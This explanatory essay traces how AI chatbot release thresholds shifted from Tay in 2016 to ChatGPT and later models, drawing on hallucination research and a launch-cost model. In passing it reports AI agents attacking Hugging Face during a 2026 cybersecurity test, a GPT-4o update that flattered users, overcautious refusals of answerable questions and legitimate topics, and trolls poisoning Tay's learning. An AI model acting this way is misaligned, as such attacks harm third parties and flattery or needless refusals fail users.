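# How one public launch resets what counts as an acceptable error rate for AI products

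## What a release threshold is and what can move it

A release threshold is the worst level of error a company will accept in a product it releases to the public. All software has faults, so every software maker has such a threshold, even if it is unwritten. For chatbots and other products built on language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it), the threshold seems to have moved a long way in a short time. From 2016 to late 2022, the large technology companies mostly kept these products in the laboratory or withdrew them when they produced bad output. Within months of one rival's launch, Google and Microsoft were offering them to the public.

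In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and took it down on 17 November after three days. VentureBeat attributed the outcry to output that sounded plausible but was false. On 30 November OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT, which had the same fault but stayed online. OpenAI (2022) admitted in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and called the release a research preview, which presented it as an unfinished experiment. More than a million people signed up in five days, according to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, whom Fortune (2022) cited.

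The main dates between March 2016 and December 2026:

- March 2016: Microsoft launches the chatbot Tay and, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, apologises for it two days later.
- August 2022: Meta's chatbot BlenderBot makes racist comments and stays up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.
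- November 2022: Meta withdraws Galactica; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Google presents its chatbot Bard, which makes an error in its own advertisement.
- May 2024: Google gives AI Overviews, its written summaries above search results, to all US users; PPC Land recalls one that suggested glue to keep cheese on pizza.
- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users.
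- July 2026: OpenAI models attack the company Hugging Face in an incident involving a cybersecurity test.
- September 2026: OpenAI changes the published hallucination rate of its GPT-6 Astra model twice in about a day.
- October 2026: the testing firm Artificial Analysis launches a harder version of its hallucination test.

### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns which strings of words are probable in a large body of text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. An obscure person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, and no pattern in the rest of the text helps predict it.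 When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They derive a lower bound on such errors by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging, if one counts as "valid" every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must then also generate badly:

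error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The middle term is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

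The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to say "I don't know", but often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does. They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

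Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and others that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, and *Innovation* (2026) shows, under certain statistical assumptions, that a model which produces statements absent from its training text will very probably hallucinate too. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system combining a database of answers with a calculator, and answering "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. These positions are closer than they look, because such a system would refuse nearly everything and nobody would want it as a chatbot.

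A developer therefore has some choice about how often its product is wrong, but reducing falsehoods leads to more refusals. OpenAI said at ChatGPT's launch that training the model to be cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Reducing falsehoods need not cause as many needless refusals as it did then. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten fairly small models and found that their internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. The models still leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones (range 11% to 41%). Components that favour answering act in the early layers of the network, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small added program that reads these components raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain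 by 12.2 percentage points, with fewer needless refusals.

### The measured rate, the tolerated rate and the threshold

An error rate is the share of a system's answers or actions that are wrong by a stated test, and it means nothing without that test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. A model that gets 68 questions in 100 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 16 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 16% of its responses were false. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on this test, 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate of all, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined or hedged on almost everything it could not answer.

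Even one company's figure for a single model can change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed such changes to noise of a few percentage points between test runs. That is a fair description of most tests, but here noise of that size is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card, the technical document published with the model, did not give the number of questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which gave thirteen developers an average score of 40 out of 100, also found that developers often disclosed little about how they ran their evaluations.

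The tolerated error rate is the level of error that users, press and investors put up with before they punish the maker. It can depend on who or what makes the errors. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a February 2022 poll of 44 staff in a hospital radiology department. They would accept mistakes in 11.3% of knee arthritis reports from human colleagues, but in only 6.8% of those from an AI system. The poll was informal and limited to one department, and what people say they would accept may differ from what they forgive.

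Each company sets its own release threshold. The threshold may be below the error rate the public tolerates, if managers expect more anger than would come, or above it, if they think the anger is worth bearing. ChatGPT's reception could have changed managers' thresholds by showing them what the public would put up with, without changing any model's accuracy.

### False statements, offensive behaviour and unwanted actions

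"Error" also covers different kinds of failure. Galactica's main problem was false statements. Tay's was offensive behaviour, and the flattering GPT-4o update was a similar failure, because both disturbed people whether or not what they said was accurate. The attack on Hugging Face was an unwanted action by an agent, a model that can operate other software. A reader can disbelieve a false statement, but an agent may do damage before anyone notices.

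Companies hold these failures to very different standards. Google reported in *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post about the odd search summaries, that harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content appeared on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. On accuracy, it said only that the summaries were "on par" with featured snippets, an older search feature, and gave no accuracy figure for either. It added that the summaries generally did not "hallucinate", because the mistakes came from misread questions or poor web pages. That distinction may matter to an engineer, but the advice about glue was still wrong.

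OpenAI made a similar distinction in its review process. Safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, could block a launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had used tests of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly".

### A simple launch rule

A little arithmetic shows how a threshold can move while the product stays the same. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no company has said that it uses one like it. Let G be the gain from launching, e the error rate, N the number of answers the product will give, and k the cost to the company of each error. Let W be the cost of waiting: what the company expects to lose by staying out of the market while rivals are in it. Launching brings in G − eNk. Staying out brings in −W. The company launches if

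G − eNk > −W

and the highest error rate it will accept is therefore

e* = (G + W) / (Nk)

Take a product with G = $10 million and N = 100 million answers.

| Situation | W | k | e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successful rival | $0 | $2 | 5% |
| A rival's success raises the cost of waiting | $20 million | $2 | 15% |
| A rival's success makes the public more forgiving | $0 | $1 | 10% |
| Both | $20 million | $1 | 30% |

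The two effects multiply, so a tripling from one and a doubling from the other raise the threshold sixfold with no change in the model. They are hard to tell apart from outside, though, because one event can involve both. When Bard made its mistake, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value in a day. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger linked the fall both to the error and to fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The error bears on k and the fear on W, but the share price reflects only their combined effect.

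Incumbents, large companies with an established product and brand to lose, start with a lower threshold. With the same $10 million gain, a billion answers and a cost of $4 per error, e* is 0.25%. W would have to reach $190 million to raise e* to the smaller company's initial 5%. Google's managers reasoned similarly in December 2022. In BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean tell staff that Google has similar technology but that a failure would do more damage to its reputation, and Entrepreneur quotes Dean on the need to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

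An incumbent's size alone does not explain its caution. If the gain grows in proportion to the number of answers, N cancels out of G/(Nk), and the caution has to come from k or from a smaller gain per answer. Google had reason to expect a smaller gain because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, a single direct answer takes up space where search advertisements would go. A newcomer can also become large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by spring 2025, while Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users* gave AI Overviews more than 2 billion a month.

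In an older economic model, size pushes the other way. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) examines software firms that can patch a product after selling it. A patch costs about the same however many copies it repairs, so in the published version of the paper, a larger market gives the firm more reason to release a buggier product earlier. Competition can also bring the release forward. This reasoning applies to a chatbot only as far as a patch undoes the damage, and a patch does little about a screenshot that has already spread widely.

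The rule's most important omission is harm to others that the company doesn't pay for. If each error in the first example also cost users $8, counting that harm would cut the acceptable rate from 5% to 1%. Counting benefits to users that the company cannot charge for would raise the rate again. W is a loss to the company, but it may not be a loss to anyone else if customers switch to a rival.

The rule also leaves out severity. A one-in-a-million chance of a million-dollar disaster costs the company a dollar per answer on average, and so does a 50% chance of a two-dollar nuisance, yet few people would call those products equally fit for release. Kalai and colleagues meet the same difficulty in grading, where the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect real harm, which depends on the question, the application and the user. The rule leaves out timing too, since its only options are launching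 and staying out. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make the same complaint about companies' safety frameworks, their published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. In their model, a developer can delay general release to give defenders the system first.

Companies do not publish a single e*. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let hallucination and other behaviour problems block a launch, if necessary on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", but it named no number. Outsiders can only infer limits on the threshold from what companies release or hold back. A release suggests that the error rate, as the company measured it, was below the threshold. Holding a product back suggests that the rate was above it, or that the company was more concerned about running costs or lost advertising. Google kept its chatbot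 LaMDA from general release in 2022 and released Bard early in 2023. Its threshold rose in between if the two were about equally prone to error, but may not have moved if Bard was much more accurate.

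## How fear of embarrassment kept chatbots from the public, 2016 to 2022

Google was reluctant to release LaMDA for several reasons, including a failure at Microsoft six years earlier. Microsoft had already launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. By March 2016 about 40 million people were using it, according to a blog post by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, quoted by Santa Clara University. Some of them confided in it about heartbreak or a lost job.

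On 23 March 2016 Microsoft tried something similar in English. It put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and several other apps, with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, and invited people to make it smarter by talking to it. Trolls sent Tay deliberately offensive phrases, which corrupted the data it was learning from (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The Philadelphia Inquirer recalled that Tay was soon calling for a race war and suggesting that Hitler had been right. It also directed abuse at real individuals, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

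XiaoIce had run in China for about two years without a scandal like Tay's. Peter Bright of Ars Technica suspected, without testing the idea, that censorship had protected it, because Chinese users hold back offensive messages for fear of losing their accounts and censors delete much of what still gets posted. If he is right, Microsoft could learn very little from XiaoIce's 40 million users about how uncensored users would treat Tay. Chatbot designers outside Microsoft said that Tay's makers had plainly failed to anticipate the attack.

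Lee apologized on the Friday of the same week in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated effort by some users and said the tweets did not represent "who we are or what we stand for". He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*).

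Microsoft gave no test or numerical threshold for meeting the condition, and the end of the apology made it look hard to meet. Lee wrote there that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that AI developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums" (reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*). So Microsoft wanted to foresee attacks before going public again, but thought that developers learned to foresee them by going public. Google spent the next six years looking for failures mostly in private, while Meta eventually looked for them in public.

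### Google's refusals

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the network design behind most modern language models, later joined the work, and the chatbot was then renamed LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that some employees worried about the risks of such programs because of what had happened to Tay.

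Google described Meena to the public in January 2020. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) explains how its quality was measured. Paid raters held about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots and judged first whether each reply made sense, then whether it was specific. A reply failed the first test if it was confusing, illogical or factually wrong. "That's nice" fails the second because it makes sense after almost any remark. The score is the average of the percentages of replies that passed each test. Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%.

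Google had published a score showing that Meena came close to people in one quality, but Adiwardana and Luong announced that the company would not release a demonstration to outsiders because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. They gave no figure for either problem.

According to Fox Business, De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot and to build it into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration. The team would have accepted a limited release. Google's leadership refused that too, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project. Google replied that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, that it had barred wider releases for various reasons, and that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product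 reliable and safe enough for daily use.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced those seven principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The Philadelphia Inquirer also attributes them to a consumer backlash against Duplex, a Google system that telephoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a machine. One principle was that AI should be "built and tested for safety". It did not specify how safe a product had to be, so the release threshold depended on whoever interpreted the principle.

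In practice, executives decided whether to release a chatbot. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute in 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people who warned of harms had never had much power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." She thought Google was slow because it had no business reason strong enough to justify risking its reputation.

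Reputational caution means holding a product back because its failures would damage the company's name or existing business. There is decent evidence of it at Google, though most comes from anonymous sources. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives feared public demonstrations could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Others told The Philadelphia Inquirer that products never came out because of fear of bad publicity, for example if a model showed bias. They also mentioned liability, which could be greater for a single answer in Google's own words than for a list of links.

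Google's official reasons were safety, fairness and reliability. These are hard to separate from fear of embarrassment, because a racist reply violates a fairness principle and also brings bad press. Engineers whose project has been refused may be inclined to blame timidity even when the concern was safety, and a company may prefer to cite safety when it was afraid of embarrassment.

Google first showed LaMDA to the public at its annual conference in May 2021, where Pichai played two prerecorded conversations that researchers had prepared days earlier. LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. Because the conversations were recorded, trolls could not provoke LaMDA during the demonstration. The accompanying post, Google's *LaMDA*, called adherence to the AI principles "the most important question" and listed bias, hateful speech and misleading information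 among the risks. The Assistant team, whose product had more than 500 million monthly users at the time, also experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not open it to the public. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 to found Character.AI.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, told Fox Business that Google considered releasing a version of it at its May 2022 conference. He said the company decided against it after his conclusions started an internal argument. Google, which later fired him, said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data-security rules. If Lemoine's account is accurate, LaMDA's error rate had little to do with the decision.

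At that conference, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few small demonstrations of LaMDA. Pichai (2022) said that thousands of employees had tried the model and warned that it might still give inaccurate or offensive replies. One demonstration described imaginary scenes, another broke a goal into smaller tasks, and a third talked about dogs. If the user brought up cricket, the third was supposed to steer the conversation back to dogs.

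Access was also narrow. Quartz described a "heavily guarded release", by invitation to selected academics, researchers and policymakers. In August 2022 Google opened a waiting list and began admitting small groups in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022), and New Zealand followed. Google (2022) said that testers posing as attackers had found subtle faults. The model had trouble telling harmless prompts from hostile ones, so it sometimes failed to answer when certain terms came up. It also stereotyped people by gender and culture. Google added filters, which it said had reduced the risk but not removed it.

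### BlenderBot 3 stays up

Meta was bolder, and on 5 August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page. It had released a new version of this research chatbot every year since 2020. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), internet access and a long-term memory. Meta limited the page to adults in the United States, who had to acknowledge that the chatbot might make untrue or offensive statements and promise not to provoke any on purpose.

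Meta's chatbot was in trouble by Monday. Bloomberg (2022) reported that it claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which it called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". The technology writer John Gruber also got it to make a false claim about the election. Gruber (2022) wrote that Meta's failure to take the chatbot down "boggles my mind", which suggests that by then at least some commentators took it for granted that a company would withdraw such a chatbot. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, also recalled how quickly Tay was withdrawn, but thought Meta's decision to keep its chatbot online was fair enough.

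Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the decision in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She found the offensive responses painful, but argued that researchers needed public demonstrations to build robust systems. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations in a few days. Across 260,000 messages, users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's responses as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsensical.

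If the percentages refer to all 260,000, about 290 responses were inappropriate. The number could well be higher, since only a quarter of participants gave feedback. Either way, a low rate did little to help Meta's public image, because the news stories relied on a few screenshots, and a popular chatbot will produce a few bad ones at almost any error rate.

Meta did learn from leaving BlenderBot 3 online. Import AI (2023), a newsletter, reports that about 30% of participants had been hostile or had sent toxic messages, behaviour of the kind Microsoft had failed to foresee. Meta used the conversations to train a successor, and evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. This gives some support to the argument at the end of Lee's apology, although the evaluation was Meta's own.

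In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe". Meta had set it to change the subject if a user asked about religion, for instance, whereas ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress. Meta AI had acknowledged in its launch post that avoiding sensitive topics could make the chatbot less engaging, and had accepted that tradeoff. Yet changing the subject had not prevented the antisemitic remarks or the bad headlines.

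LeCun's explanation is probably incomplete. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI had spent two years improving its models with feedback from public users. BlenderBot might have been less interesting than ChatGPT even without restrictions.

Meta also had limited tolerance for bad publicity. A person familiar with its internal deliberations told the same newspaper that before launching a product or publishing research, employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicising the work, including how people might misinterpret it. Even a harmless product could fail on that question. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and compliance experts checked products against a 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission on user data. Three months after releasing BlenderBot, Meta withdrew Galactica.

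### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

OpenAI also held back a language model in this period, but it cited the risk of misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time over the next nine months, while researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from those versions.

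| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Worry about misuse grows as a model improves, because convincing fake news is more dangerous than clumsy fake news. The risk of embarrassment mostly falls, since it comes from bad output. OpenAI showed little sign of embarrassment over GPT-2. In its announcement, the company volunteered that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that only about half its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics. Two years later, Google introduced LaMDA with conversations that its researchers had prepared in advance.

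Because OpenAI feared misuse, it could also look for evidence of it. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it, and the discussion had died down by May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too low to rely on alone. When OpenAI released the full model, it cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was also more willing to release it because the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. People could examine this evidence and disagree with OpenAI's judgement, whereas Google offered nothing comparable for Meena.

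This kind of delay works only while others cannot build the same thing. Students in Munich and at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that keeping it secret was no longer workable. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that staged release still had supporters four years later, and that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into a similar attempt.

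The two reasons for delay overlap. Solaiman and colleagues cite Tay as a "canonical example" of misuse by people with few skills, and they are right that trolls caused the damage. But Tay's tweets immediately and visibly hurt Microsoft's reputation, whereas a fake news article written with GPT-2 would have hurt whoever believed it, and readers might never have connected it with OpenAI. A company that worries only about embarrassment has little reason to delay a model if nobody will trace the harm back to the company.

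### From one failure to many vetoes

Tay affected Google's decisions without costing Google anything. The process seems to have had four steps:

1. **A chatbot fails in public at another company.** Staff elsewhere see how a crowd can turn a chatbot against its maker, and how quickly.

2. **People remember the failure as the standard example.** In 2021, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) used "Instigator (Tay) effect" as the name for any case of a chatbot producing harmful content. Quartz was still citing Tay in 2022 to explain Google's caution, along with a 2015 incident in which Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. By then the comparison was partly out of date. Tay had learned from users as it went along, whereas Solaiman and colleagues thought such poisoning unlikely for GPT-2, because its training was already finished. Hostile prompts remained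 a danger.

3. **More people get a veto.** Technology companies admitted that around 2016 they had launched chatbots with few ethical safeguards and dealt with problems through later updates, according to Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021). Microsoft set up an ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM did so in 2018. By 2021 panels of executives had blocked new emotion-analysis features at Google and restricted voice imitation at Microsoft. Tay was only one cause of this, and at Google, Project Maven was probably a bigger one. If any of several reviewers can stop a launch, the company's threshold is that of the strictest, e* = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), so an extra reviewer can lower it but never raise it. Reviewers who would take the blame for a scandal, and get no credit for a success, have every reason to be strict.

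4. **The company shows a narrower product, or none.** In the launch rule, e* = (G + W) / (Nk), a small demonstration reduces N, the number of answers. Limiting the conversation to dogs probably reduces k, the cost of each error, as well. A model too unreliable for Assistant's 500 million users can then be acceptable in AI Test Kitchen. The drawback is that a few invited people talking about dogs reveal very little about what the general public would put up with from a chatbot that talks about everything, and in November 2022 Google still had not found out.

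## Why Galactica was withdrawn and ChatGPT was not

Meta withdrew Galactica 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both systems wrote fluent falsehoods, and both companies warned users about them. The two launches look like a natural experiment in what people will forgive, except that they differed in much else:

| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A team of eight at Meta | OpenAI |
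| Stated purpose | To store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge | To collect feedback on a conversational model |
| First audience | Mainly scientists, though anyone could visit | The general public, including many AI researchers |
| Warnings | Four disclaimers about hallucination on the site | A list of limitations in the launch post |
| Refusals | A filter that blocked certain topics | Training to refuse, plus a filter |
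| Format | Documents such as literature reviews and encyclopedia articles | Conversation |
| Typical errors | Invented references, wrong details, articles on absurd subjects | False statements, bad arithmetic, some biased answers |
| Outcome | Demo withdrawn on the third day | Still online, with over 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 |

### Galactica's three days

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) built Galactica because scientists were writing far more papers than anyone could read, submitting an average of 516 a day to a single preprint server. They trained the model on 48 million papers, along with textbooks, reference works and scientific databases, hoping this selected material would serve science better than text scraped from the web. They predicted that language models would be the next interface to scientific knowledge.

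According to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), Meta's website presented Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", and visitors could ask it for literature reviews, lecture notes or encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun tweeted on launch day that Galactica would turn a typed prompt into a paper with references and formulas.

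Some of the output that drew ridicule was so absurd that few readers would believe it. Users got Galactica to write an encyclopedia entry on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* reports that it also affirmed the existence of land squids and named 29 as the highest prime number. Scientists worried more about errors that only a specialist would catch. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and got answers that cited real authors for papers that did not exist. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in a thread quoted by Vice. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, tried their own fields and found the right buzzwords attached to the wrong details, such as features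 of one algorithm credited to a related one. They pointed out that an explanation is little use if the reader has to be an expert to check it.

Meta's filter made Galactica's problems worse. Vice reported that queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, a serious gap in a tool for researchers. The filter also blocked articles about naked mole rats but allowed instructions for making a bomb.

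LeCun defended Galactica throughout. He compared it to a driving assistant, which is convenient but doesn't think for the driver, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). When the demo went offline, he complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it", and he told CNET that the team had removed it because they were "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter", as Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* recounts. He was still annoyed in 2024, when he blamed Black and two other critics, Gary Marcus and Grady Booch, by name and said that language models had, if anything, helped scientific publishing (Naik, 2024). Marcus had called Galactica a possible tipping point in the spread of misinformation. Even if he was wrong about that, Galactica still gave incorrect references.

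Ross Taylor, who led the project, was more self-critical. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2023), he said that his overstretched team had "lost situational awareness" and released "a base model without checks". They had wanted to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists asked about other things. Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the model's "temperature" for the demo, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate, so Meta was partly responsible for the fault that scientists complained about most. Taylor also hinted at an undisclosed reason for the withdrawal, which he was not sure he could discuss, so the outcry may not fully explain it.

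A year later, Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project Meta had never meant to be a product, that people wrongly expected to write their papers with it, and that Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations. This explanation is only half convincing, because Taylor's team did intend Galactica to help people write papers. Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to supply a "co-pilot for writing papers". He and his colleagues had also used Galactica to help write their own paper, including the abstract.

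Meta became more careful afterwards. Fortune (2023) noted that Meta had announced little in the following months about putting generative AI into Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it, which LeCun said was because of the reaction to Galactica.

### Whether Galactica hallucinated less

Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The main evidence is TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Taylor and colleagues ran a multiple-choice version before the launch, and the largest Galactica model picked the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, Meta's general-purpose model, and 19% for BLOOM, another large model. Galactica also recalled 68.2% of a set of equations, compared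 with 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

So Galactica beat two larger models on truthfulness while still getting about three questions in four wrong. The test also reveals little about the complaints, because picking an answer from a list differs from producing a reference, few of the questions resemble what a scientist would ask, and the higher temperature made the demo's citations less reliable than the model's best. *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the developers' technical description on Hugging Face, describes the model as "often prone to hallucination", especially on less popular and less cited concepts. Kalai and colleagues later predicted this pattern for facts that seldom appear in training text.

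Pineau may well be right about the general-purpose models of 2022, but the relevant comparison is with ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that Galactica hallucinated less than ChatGPT did. Anyone can still download Galactica, so it is at least still possible to measure how often it hallucinates.

The figures on bias are similar. Taylor and colleagues tested the models on 1,508 sentence pairs, each with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would prefer the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Galactica preferred it in 60.5% of pairs, GPT-3 in 67.2% and OPT in 69.5%. Galactica still became known for racist articles, just as BlenderBot 3 had become known for the replies people screenshotted, even though few of its replies were flagged.

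### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff had low hopes for ChatGPT. Greg Brockman told Forbes that none of them had found it very useful, and in the autumn of 2022 the company shelved it to work on tools for particular fields. It reversed that decision in November after those tools failed to catch on internally, according to the Forbes passage quoted by Willison (2025). About 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried a prototype, and only around a tenth used it every day.

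That last figure comes from The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which has the fullest account of the decision. Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, the stronger model in development, or at least for a more polished product. Galactica's failure added to their worries. John Schulman, a co-founder, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued for releasing the technology early. With two weeks left in November, Schulman chose the last day of the month for the launch. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving break and spent much of those two weeks attacking its own system, because nobody had yet tested its security.

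Competition also played a part. Altman hoped to beat a rival to market, while some employees feared that the company was rushing out an unfinished product, according to the account excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Managers told staff not to describe the release as a product launch. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it had happened, as The Atlantic reported in a passage quoted by Willison (2023). Helen Toner, then a director, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board did not know in advance and learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

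Almost everyone at OpenAI underestimated ChatGPT's audience. In an internal poll, most guesses ran from 10,000 to 50,000 users. The Atlantic's source remembered a top guess of 100,000, whereas The Verge heard that someone had suggested a million and that colleagues had called this wildly optimistic. A million people signed up in the first five days, 20 to 100 times as many as most staff had guessed. If each used it about as much as expected, the number of answers, N, was also 20 to 100 times higher than expected. Under the launch rule, the acceptable error rate falls as N rises. OpenAI had accepted ChatGPT's errors for a small experiment. Leaving it online for a million people was a second, much larger decision, and by then the gain from staying online, G, had grown too.

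In the launch post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT gave false answers, usually guessed at the meaning of ambiguous questions, and sometimes followed harmful instructions, and that a slight rewording could change whether the model could answer a question. The company explained that falsehoods were hard to remove partly because the later stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against. Human-written examples could also mislead the model, because the writers drew on knowledge that the model might lack.

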